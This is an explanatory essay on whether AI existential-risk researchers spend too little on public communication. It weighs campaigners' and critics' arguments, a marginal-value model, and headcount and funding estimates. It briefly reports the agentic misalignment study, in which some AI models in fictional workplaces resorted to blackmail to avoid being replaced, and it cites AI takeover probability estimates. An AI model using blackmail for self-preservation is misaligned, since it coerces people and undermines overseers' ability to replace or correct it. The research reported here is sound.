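# Do Researchers Under-Invest in Public Communication About Existential Risk?

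## The claim and the people who make it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who study these dangers say their fields put too little effort into telling the public about them. Others think the effort reaches the wrong audience with the wrong message, or that more of it would make things worse. Most of the recent dispute concerns AI.

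The definition covers extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovered, and a world in which people survived but had permanently lost all control to AI systems. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler idea that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Dying out early would be a catastrophe, but dying out as late as physics allows would not be one in any sense that matters to a decision.

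Congress adopted the narrower definition in 2022, when it defined existential risk in the U.S. Code to mean only human extinction. It added a second term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This is close to ordinary usage, in which a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large part of the world's population, whether or not humanity survives. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe under this definition, but probably not an existential one.

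Estimates of how often people raise existential risk depend on the terms used and how bad an outcome has to be to count. In 2026 the French think tank CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the string "cyber" in 518 of them and "takeover" in one, as its head, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, reported in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). A reader then had an AI model check the submissions for meaning instead of exact words, and found that 108, about 7%, raised the loss of human control over AI or something like it. Segerie went back and found that about nine, or 0.6%, discussed extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

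### Four kinds of work

People who worry about these risks do several different things for a living, and the argument goes wrong when they slide between them.

Technical work is research that aims to understand or reduce a risk directly. In the "agentic misalignment" study, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put models into fictional workplaces and found that some would resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Public communication aims to inform or persuade people outside the field and outside government, through books, videos, interviews, open letters and talks. *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a 2026 report in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a bootcamp in Berkeley for TikTok creators and other influencers who might tell a mass audience about existential risk.

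Samuel Buteau, who lobbied alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, got members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement on superintelligence, and hearings followed. To recruit new people into the field, Segerie founded a series of training camps called ML4Good. By his count, about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work on AI safety or in related posts.

The categories overlap. Segerie shows the agentic misalignment results in all his presentations to policymakers, so this technical work has become a lobbying tool. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lists research, field-building and advocacy as its mission. No one can tell from an organisation's name how it balances these activities.

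### Who the researchers are

"Researchers" covers three groups with different degrees of freedom to speak. University scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, have tenure and no product to sell. Safety staff inside AI companies test and restrain the models their employers build, and some of them reach a wide public only by leaving. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). The third group works at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has turned from research towards public outreach.

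Many of the people who now explain AI risk to the public come from television, marketing or social media and belong to none of these groups.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known piece of public communication by AI researchers is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

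The Center explained on the same page that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. The statement would also create common knowledge, meaning that each expert would learn how many others shared the worry, and would know that the others had learned it too. The intended audience therefore included the field itself. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private, as Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (New York Times, 2023).

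More than 350 people had signed when Roose wrote. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Company scientists, nonprofit staff and some people from outside the field, such as Bill Gates and the climate scientist Alan Robock, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and Hinton and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

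The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because the signers disagreed about the details. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It collected more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading companies. The Center did not ask for any specific action, and the chief executives of those companies signed. But readers learn from the sentence only that eminent people are worried, not how AI might kill anyone, how likely that is or what to do about it.

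It also took very little time. Hendrycks and his staff had to draft and circulate the sentence, but each signatory spent only a few minutes on it. Communication of this sort hardly competes with research, although some people talk as if every hour spent on one were taken from the other.

### Too little

Otto Barten, a Dutch physicist and engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He and his colleagues argued in their founding post that existential risk was neglected, and that communicating with a general audience was the most neglected part. Researchers understandably put good research first. The founders thought wider awareness would bring more talent, funding and institutes, and a higher place on the political agenda.

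The founders also addressed the fear that publicity would cause panic, passivity or political polarisation. They had looked at social media responses to existing books and articles about existential risk and seen little of any of these. This evidence is weak because people who comment on an article in The Economist are a small and unusual sample, and the worst side effects critics have in mind, such as a government deciding to race for the technology, would not show up in the comments. The founders' belief that no other organisation specialised in this work is also well out of date.

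Barten has since put public awareness of AI existential risk in the United States at around 15%, and he blames that figure for the failure of laws such as California's SB-1047. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶a̶

 partial explanation at best: California's legislature passed that bill, and the governor vetoed it.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, makes a related diagnosis in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He holds that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, but that policy organisations act as if people had heard the case and needed persuading, and so worry too much about looking respectable. If he is right, plain information should achieve a lot.

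The fullest recent version comes from Segerie. He argues that companies and governments already fail to apply safety measures that everyone knows about, so a shortage of ideas cannot be what holds the field back. He guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. To show what political will might buy, he cites Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in something like today's world and about 19% under a strong international agreement. (Greenblatt's earlier figure for the agreement was 7%.)

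Even if those numbers are right, they only give the value of getting the agreement. Segerie concludes that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and to support that he needs the value of adding one more advocate. One commenter also doubted that the known safety measures would be enough, and Segerie replied that the way to find out is to apply them. He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

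He also mostly wants lobbying. He distinguishes between convincing policymakers and using public pressure to make inaction politically costly, and grants that both matter, but he focuses the essay on policymakers. A reader could accept nearly all of it and still not want more YouTube videos.

### The wrong message, or the wrong audience

Celia Ford, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), describes a field whose members mostly talk to each other, in long blog posts and closed meetings. She interviewed several campaigners who want to start from what ordinary people, the "normies" of the title, already care about.

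John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to approach the subject by "side roads", through parents' worries about their children and neighbours' worries about data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says lost jobs and surveillance are the symptoms, and the disease is a small set of unaccountable investors and executives. He thinks the people who already feel the harm will fight hardest, and that talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for content creators, blames the way specialists explain the risk. He says his own parents can follow the argument when someone takes the trouble to explain it.

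Ford points to a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. That ranking is a reason to link extinction risk to more popular causes, but it is also what one would expect if, as Barten complains, hardly anyone has explained the risk to the public.

None of these campaigners says the total effort is about right, and Sherman and Singh plainly want more. But their objection would apply at any budget, because if the message fails, doubling the number of people who deliver it will not do much.

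### More would do harm

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), thinks the campaigners' plan would backfire. A popular movement needs a few simple, stable demands, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Supporters also can't see whether they are reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seatbelts to speed limits. Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift towards whatever is popular and to be taken over by the causes that drew people in, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies.

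Leicht also thinks a mass movement would undermine opposition that is already effective. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly, he argues, because they believed the opposition to it was spontaneous. Had safety funders spent the previous year organising that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Opponents would also blame experts for the movement's worst moments. These objections apply much less to a book or a lecture, and Leicht himself favours narrow groups with a real constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode.

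Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has funded much AI safety work, describes a different way warnings can go wrong in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI will be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The friend has to accept the power before the danger makes sense, and the power is easier to grasp. So the friend accepts only the first point, concludes that the right country or company must build powerful AI first, and tries to help it do so. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, which he does not identify, and he worries most about national security officials.

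He disagrees with the view that warnings about AI have so far done more harm than good by attracting investment. His remedy is to communicate better, by explaining how an AI system could come to threaten the people who built it in enough detail that the listener could defend the point in an argument. But he wants this from people who are good at communicating. He thinks the few people who could do groundbreaking research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, should mostly do that research.

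### Researchers' time and the field's budget

Karnofsky's advice is consistent because "researchers should do more public communication" can mean either that individual researchers should spend more of their working hours on it or that the field should employ more people to do it.

Hiring communicators can take less away from research than asking researchers to communicate. Suppose a field with 100 researchers wants five more full-time jobs' worth of communication. If every researcher gives up one day in twenty, the field loses five researchers' worth of research, and much of the new communication comes from people who aren't good at it. If the field hires five communicators instead, the researchers keep all their research time. The salaries might have paid for more researchers, but only if able candidates were waiting for funding. Where talent is scarcer than funding, the field loses very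 little research by hiring communicators.

Segerie uses this distinction to answer the objection that organisations lose access to officials who come to see them as advocates. He accepts that the danger is real, but replies that it affects who should do the advocacy and doesn't settle how much the field should do in total. Some organisations can keep their access while others campaign publicly.

Hired communicators cannot fully replace researchers. The 2023 statement made news because Hinton and Bengio had signed it, and 350 publicists could not have had the same effect. An organisation that hires for reach will also sometimes get a spokesperson whose statements it cannot defend, and then a researcher has to spend time on communication after all. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks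 later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language.

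## Turning the claim into a test

The share of a field's staff who talk to the public does not show whether the field has too few of them, about enough, or too many. A hospital employs far more nurses than surgeons, but this does not mean it is short of surgeons. To find out, an administrator would have to compare what one more surgeon would add with what one more nurse would add for the same money. Testing whether a field under-invests in public communication requires the same kind of comparison between communicators and other staff.

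Asking about the next person hired makes the claim testable. A field has a communication deficit if the next unit of effort, such as one person's work for a year, would reduce the risk more in public communication than in technical work. Economists call the good done by the next unit its marginal value, which can differ greatly from the average value of everything done so far. The first warnings from Hinton and Bengio may have done so much good that communication has a high average value, even if a hundredth podcast episode would do almost nothing.

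Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who wrote on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives another reason to distrust averages. Extra effort today usually only brings a result forward, because somebody would have done the work later. Averages would be the right guide only if nobody could. The same applies to publicity, since some of the people a campaign persuades this year would have changed their minds anyway as the technology improved.

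### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people do technical work and 100 communicate with the public. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Write T for the technical staff and C for the communicators, and let the value of their work, meaning the reduction in risk, be

a·ln(T) + b·ln(C)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are weights for how much each kind of work matters. A logarithm grows more and more slowly: going from 100 people to 200 adds as much as going from 200 to 400.

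The slope of ln(T) is 1/T, so one more technical worker adds about a/1,000, and one more communicator adds about b/100. The communicator therefore adds more if and only if b/a is greater than 0.1. This means there is a deficit if doubling the communication staff would do more than a tenth as much good as doubling the technical staff.

If b/a is 0.2, the next communicator adds twice as much as the next researcher. Researchers should then switch to communication until there are 183 communicators and 917 researchers, when the next person does equal good in either job. Moving all 83 people does only about as much good as hiring 35 extra researchers. If b/a is 0.05, the field already has too many communicators, even though they make up only 9% of the staff, and 48 of them should switch to research.

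The formula also shows what someone has to believe to accept a particular target. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie cites a count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He thinks the ratio should be closer to one to one, or perhaps three advocates to each researcher. On this formula, one to one is right only if doubling the advocates would do as much good as doubling the researchers, and three to one only if it would do three times as much. His figures are for policy work, so they are weak evidence about YouTube videos or alignment research, but the same reasoning applies there.

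The logarithm is a guess, but a reasonable one for research. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many very different problems, where people tend to take the best and cheapest opportunities first. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States follow roughly the same pattern.

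Cotton-Barratt thinks the law might also cover lobbying for a range of related policy changes. But the law applies only to one-off problems that are not too similar, whereas a public campaign repeats much the same message to many people. He also expects returns to be above the curve when a field is new and below it when the field is nearly finished, and communication about AI risk is still fairly new.

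### What changes the answer

Communicators need evidence to present. Segerie used to think the field had enough demonstrations of dangerous behaviour by AI models, but changed his mind after the agentic misalignment study, which he calls a substantial improvement. An extra researcher may therefore help in two ways, by reducing the risk directly and by supplying evidence for communicators to use. If the evidence is worth as much as the direct benefit, the threshold for b/a rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and a field with a ratio of 0.2 no longer has a deficit.

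The dependence of communication on research can also be a reason to fund communication. A commenter on *Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that money and talent multiply each other, so that a field's effective resources are the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. If research and communication combine in this way, an extra communicator in the example is worth ten times an extra researcher, because there are many findings and hardly anyone to explain them. To choose between the two, a funder therefore needs to know which is scarcer, as well as that communication depends on research.

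Public opinion may matter only past some threshold. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another post on the forum, points out that when a law needs a majority, an extra vote matters only if it creates that majority. Suppose a good law passes only once there are 150 communicators. The 101st adds nothing, so a test that adds one person at a time finds no deficit. But moving 50 researchers into communication at once would lose only about 0.05a of research and gain the whole value of the law. The test therefore has to use a unit of effort large enough to reach the threshold.

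If nobody knows where the threshold is, adding one communicator matters again. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 101 to 200 communicators. Each new communicator then has a one in a hundred chance of reaching it, and there is a deficit if the law is worth more than 0.1a. Segerie believes persuasion works somewhat like this. In his view, one meeting with an official does almost nothing, but several independent people making the same point can do a lot, so he wants funders to stop treating the repetition as redundant. Under the model, funders also have a reason to stop paying for more publicity once the threshold has been reached, because it then does little.

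A shortage of time can favour either research or communication. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists projects that take years to produce results, including writing a book and building a movement, but also foundational research and training students. If b/a is again 0.2, and research has an 80% chance of producing results before the danger arrives while a campaign to build a mass movement has a 30% chance, multiplying each weight by its chance lowers the ratio to 0.075, so there is no deficit. If a television interview is compared with a ten-year research programme, the chances might be reversed, and the ratio would be about 0.53.

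In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that the movement should grow first and leave most research on specific risks for later. An early hour of movement-building might produce a hundred hours of later work, whereas specific research done too soon could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But the median date for human-level AI in the survey he used was 2040, and a movement that starts now has much less time to grow. His recent estimate for AI that transforms the world has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. With a range that wide, it seems unwise to put everything into either kind of work.

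Finally, researchers differ in how good they are at communication and at research. If a researcher is a fifth as good at communication as a professional, she should move to communication only if b/a is above 0.5. If b/a is between 0.1 and 0.5, the field should hire professionals and keep her in research. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A researcher ten times as productive as her colleagues should stay in research unless b/a is above 1, even if she communicates as well as a professional.

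One commenter on Segerie's essay therefore suggested that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy, provided they meet a minimum standard. Segerie replied that the standard is lower than people assume. The tradeoff might be different again for someone like Hinton, whose name attracts news coverage.

### Why sensible people may stay quiet

A field that would gain from more communication may still not produce it. Suppose a researcher's public warning takes her ten hours and brings in recruits and funding worth one hour to each of the 1,000 researchers in her field, including her. The field gains far more than it loses. But if she counts only her own hours, she spends ten to gain one, so she says nothing, and her colleagues make the same calculation. Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they contributed, and they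 expect too little of it to be produced when contributing is voluntary.

Most people who work on existential risk care about more than their own time. But someone who wants only to reduce the risk may still protect her career, because she needs a job, collaborators and funding to do any good later. She may also reasonably think that someone better known will give the warning.

Segerie blames the way the field awards status. "There is no h-index for minds changed," he writes, referring to a score based on how often other academics cite a researcher's papers. A think tank can point to its reports but can rarely prove that it changed a minister's mind. Research also feels safer to funders, because a bad campaign may do damage rather than just waste money as a bad paper does.

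Segerie gives an example of organisations behaving in this way. Around ten civil society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, yet the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. Segerie's own think tank hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. He calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet, and they may have been. Still, each group kept its standing with officials, while any harm from leaving out the risks fell on everyone.

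All this explains why a deficit would persist if there were one, but it doesn't show that there is one, since technical safety research is a public good too. People would neglect communication in favor of research only if research brought them more salary and reputation for the same amount of good. Communication has private rewards too, such as book sales and a large following. Funders can also pay for communication that individuals wouldn't otherwise do, and they may already have eliminated any deficit.

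### When one person's warning costs everyone

The harm can also fall on other people. Ord expects some of this in 2027. A vast number of people heard about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and many news outlets reported the year as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had meant it as an important illustration, and he already thought a later date more likely. If the year passes without upheaval, Ord fears that people will dismiss the whole community, including those who never named a date.

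Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They all want to do good, but each must estimate the action's value, and each estimate contains a random error. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile.

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%. The action falls to whoever overestimates its value most, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people compare notes first or, where they can't, require a higher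 estimated value before acting, and a higher one still in a larger group.

The model fits some warnings better than others. It assumes that a single act is enough, as when a magazine published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. After the 2023 extinction statement and years of press coverage, one more sober lecture on AI risk hardly decides whether the public will hear the argument. A confident prediction of doom by a certain date is closer to the model, because colleagues can't take it back. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to keep someone else from acting.

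Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which everyone has to agree, so the most pessimistic member can stop a good project. Similarly, a joint letter that ten organisations must approve could easily lose its plainest sentence because one of them objects.

A field can have too few good warnings and too many bad ones at the same time. This would happen if careful people held back to protect themselves while careless people spoke without seeing the harm to others. Counting the warnings would not reveal either problem.

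### The argument from neglect

Forum posts often argue for communication using a test that effective altruists use to compare causes. Its criteria are a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how readily extra work makes progress. Communication about AI appears to do well on all three, because the stakes are enormous, few people do it and public opinion seems movable. *Messages, frames and messengers*, for instance, argues that nobody researches public attitudes to AI safety and gives the results away, as the organisation Climate Outreach does for climate change.

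80,000 Hours expresses the test as the product of three factors. Importance is the good done by solving each percent of the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra person. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done by one extra person, which is the marginal value.

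In the worked example, neglectedness is 1/100 for communication and 1/1,000 for technical work, and importance times tractability is b for communication and a for technical work. Neglectedness alone favors communication by a factor of ten. But b could be a hundredth of a, in which case the next person should still go into research. A post that proves communication is neglected has established only the 1/100 and the 1/1,000, which are easier to find than a and b.

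The headcounts may even reflect the right allocation. As *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains, well-informed funders who share the same values will move money around until the next dollar does equal good wherever it goes. Under the logarithmic formula, such funders would choose a ten-to-one split if a were ten times b. Among the causes they fund, neglect would not predict marginal value, and the causes with no funding would be the worst to support.

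Real funders are neither so well informed nor so united, and the same post suggests looking for reasons for neglect that are unrelated to impact. 80,000 Hours also accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, but thinks such reasons are common because society is inefficient at doing good. If Segerie is right that researchers avoid advocacy because it brings no status, that is a bad reason, and it supports his case better than the 3.6-to-1 ratio does. But if funders avoid campaigns because campaigns backfire, the neglect is justified.

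The answer also depends a good deal on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Explaining extinction risk from AI to Dutch parents is bound to look much more neglected than public discussion of the dangers of AI, which includes journalists, novelists, film studios and the heads of AI companies.

Neglect is still a decent reason to run pilot projects and experiments, since something few people have tried may turn out to be easier than anyone thought, and trying it is how to find out. But moving a tenth of a field's researchers requires an estimate of b/a.

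### What would count as evidence

Nobody can measure a and b directly, and most of the evidence measures something related. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, for example, discusses a March 2026 trial in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to material about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Willingness to act is a more useful measure than agreement with a statement, but it is still a long way from a new law. Each kind of evidence could suggest a deficit, suggest there is none, or leave the question open.

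| Step | Points to a deficit | Points away from a deficit | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people, money and time | So few communicators that even a very small b/a would clear the bar | About as many communicators as researchers, so that b/a would have to exceed 1 | A lopsided ratio with no estimate of b/a, or one that changes with who counts as a communicator |
| Comparing private beliefs with public statements | Researchers believe in a much higher risk than they state, and stay quiet to protect their careers | Private and public views match, or researchers stay quiet because they doubt the claims | Only the most worried or most outspoken researchers answer the survey |
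| Measuring public opinion | Most people have never heard the argument, and those who have want action | Most people know the argument and want action, and governments still do nothing | People say they are worried when asked, but rank the issue far below others |
| Testing messages | Randomised trials find lasting changes in what people do or are willing to do | Well-run trials find no effect, a quick fade or a backlash | Opinions shift just after reading, and nobody checks again |
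| Comparing costs | The next dollar reduces risk more in communication under most plausible assumptions | The next dollar reduces risk more in research under most plausible assumptions | Viewer minutes are cheap, but nobody can convert them into reduced risk |
| Checking earlier campaigns | Records show officials changing policy because of scientists' public warnings | Policy changed for other reasons, or failed to change despite wide public concern | A campaign and a policy change coincide, along with several other possible causes |
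| Estimating harms | Researchers look for harms and find them rare or small beside the benefits | Warnings demonstrably sped up dangerous work or split opinion by party, at a cost greater than the benefits | Insiders recall bad cases that nobody else can check |

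## Counting the people, money and time

The worked example assumed 1,000 technical workers and 100 communicators because those numbers are easy to divide. With real numbers, the formula would give the actual threshold for b/a, the weight of communication relative to research. For AI safety, there is a usable estimate of technical staff, but nobody seems to have published a count of communicators, and hardly anything is known about how researchers divide their hours.

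### People

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, who had made a similar estimate in 2022. He listed the AI safety organisations he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two half-time employees make one FTE. His totals were about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

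His figures don't quite agree with each other. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs, which matches his text, but the total printed below them is 645. He had at one point listed Apart Research twice, and a reader caught it. Removing three organisations that have closed leaves 604. For non-technical work, he gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations in the text and 489 at 45 in the table. These differences matter little compared with the guesswork in the individual rows.

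The bigger difficulty is that "non-technical" covers everything that isn't technical research. Adding up McAleese's rows by the label he gave each organisation produces this:

| Label | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support, watchdog | 3 | 26 |

The largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. Together with the British and American government institutes, the total is 85, so the "non-technical" group has more civil servants than advocates. The civil servants' main job is not to explain extinction to the public.

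So we can't use the 500 as the number of communicators, but we can use it to set bounds on that number. The table compares the 604 technical staff with the number of full-time public communicators if 10%, 30% or 50% of the 489 did that work. Under the logarithmic formula, the field has a deficit if b/a is above the value in the last column.

| Assumed share | Communicators | Technical staff per communicator | Deficit if b/a exceeds |
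|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 147 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 245 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

If doubling the number of communicators would do a fifth as much good as doubling the number of researchers, there is a deficit in the top row and none in the other two. The missing headcount therefore matters a good deal, at least to people with middling views about the value of publicity, though someone who thinks the two doublings would do equal good (b/a = 1) can ignore it.

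The 50% row is hard to believe, since it would require a large share of the think-tank researchers and officials to actually be communicators. The nine advocacy groups together make up only 16% of the total, and some of their people mostly talk to governments. The Future Society, which accounts for 18 of the 79, is largely a policy organisation, and ControlAI lobbies legislators as well as campaigning in public. Counting only the protest movement PauseAI and MIRI's outreach staff gives 25. A range of 25 to 79 puts the threshold between 0.04 and 0.13, close to the 0.1 in the worked example.

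That range is probably too low, because McAleese's list leaves out many of the specialists. It does not include John Sherman's AI Risk Network, the Existential Risk Observatory, Transformer or any of the professional YouTube channels that explain AI risk. A headcount also doesn't capture the audience an organisation reaches by paying others. ControlAI, with an estimated 10 FTEs, sponsored an episode of the popular science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The people who wrote, filmed and edited that episode spent at most a few weeks on AI risk, so they would add almost nothing to a count of FTEs.

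Ratios of researchers to advocates depend just as much on labels. Segerie's figure for American AI governance was about 3.6 to one. In McAleese's table, which covers several countries, the ratio is about two to one if only the rows labelled "research" count as research, and nearly five to one if the governance rows count too.

#### Missing researchers

The technical total also has gaps, and the largest is probably inside the AI companies. McAleese put 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40, and another was surprised at how small the numbers were. McAleese said he had used the companies' research agendas and publications to count full-time safety teams, and accepted that this could miss a lot of staff who work on safety some of the time. The total also leaves out university researchers who do relevant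 work without calling it AI safety, for much the same reason.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since his 2022 post, and reasoned that if he keeps discovering people who had been there all along, he may be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%. But part of the rise comes from a change of method, which would have raised the early figures even if he had found no one new. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

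Still, an undercount seems likely. If there were 1,200 technical workers, every threshold in the table would halve, and 49 communicators would be too few at any b/a above 0.04. Leaving out company staff makes the field look better balanced than it is, unless the count also misses the same proportion of communicators. It may, because AI companies also employ press officers and policy staff, though people will disagree about whether to count the companies' own publicity.

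#### Since 2025

McAleese made his count in September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it. He estimated that technical staff were growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, there would have been roughly 730 technical and 640 non-technical staff by September 2026, and the gap would have narrowed slightly.

Technical growth may well have been faster than 21%. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). At that rate, two cohorts a year would supply about 160 people, while 21% growth on a base of 604 would add 127 across the whole field. The comparison is rough, because some MATS alumni go into policy and others would have found safety jobs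 anyway. But there are other programmes, and most of the well-known ones train researchers.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It gave $409 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund. The digest's figures for all funders add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

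Both sums are rougher than they look. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, and the $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Some money may also be counted more than once. For example, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, which are listed in a separate row. Manifund warns about this double counting but doubts that it changes the overall picture.

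Double counting gets worse when someone adds recipients' announcements to funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to a research nonprofit from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. All three of these funders have rows in the digest. A commitment can also cover several years, so it doesn't show annual spending.

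The digest is arranged by funder, not by type of work, which is the worse problem for this question. Coefficient Giving does report a figure for technical AI safety. In 2025 it made over 200 grants for this work, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. The 2025 figure is 38% of the $409 million. The other $252 million went to everything else it funds in this area, including governance, security, training, other catastrophic risks and communication. The published numbers are consistent with communication getting a tenth of this remainder, about $25 million (about a sixth of the spending on technical work), but also with it getting a fiftieth, about $5 million.

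#### Where communication hides

Funders rarely treat communication as a separate category. Coefficient invites applications for media projects as part of "capacity-building", along with training schemes, events, coworking spaces and career advice. Its older public grant list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, puts $2.32 million for advocacy by Global Shield in the same focus area as $5.4 million for an Oxford governance initiative and $20,000 in hackathon prizes. Readers have to guess what each grant paid for from its title, and "advocacy" might mean meetings with ministers rather than public communication.

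The Future of Life Institute's spending on communication is somewhat easier to estimate. Manifund lists eight grants from the institute for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total. The media company HITRECORD received $1 million of this, so at least 14% of the listed money went to media organisations. Communication's share of all the institute's giving could be well above that, because it also runs a standing fund for people who make online content about AI safety and doesn't publish the size of those grants.

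The largest recent sum with a clearly stated purpose is for journalism. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend that amount on coverage of AI. Whether all of it belongs in the count is debatable, because a reporter with editorial independence might conclude that the danger is exaggerated. The money would then have paid for public discussion of AI risk but not for a warning.

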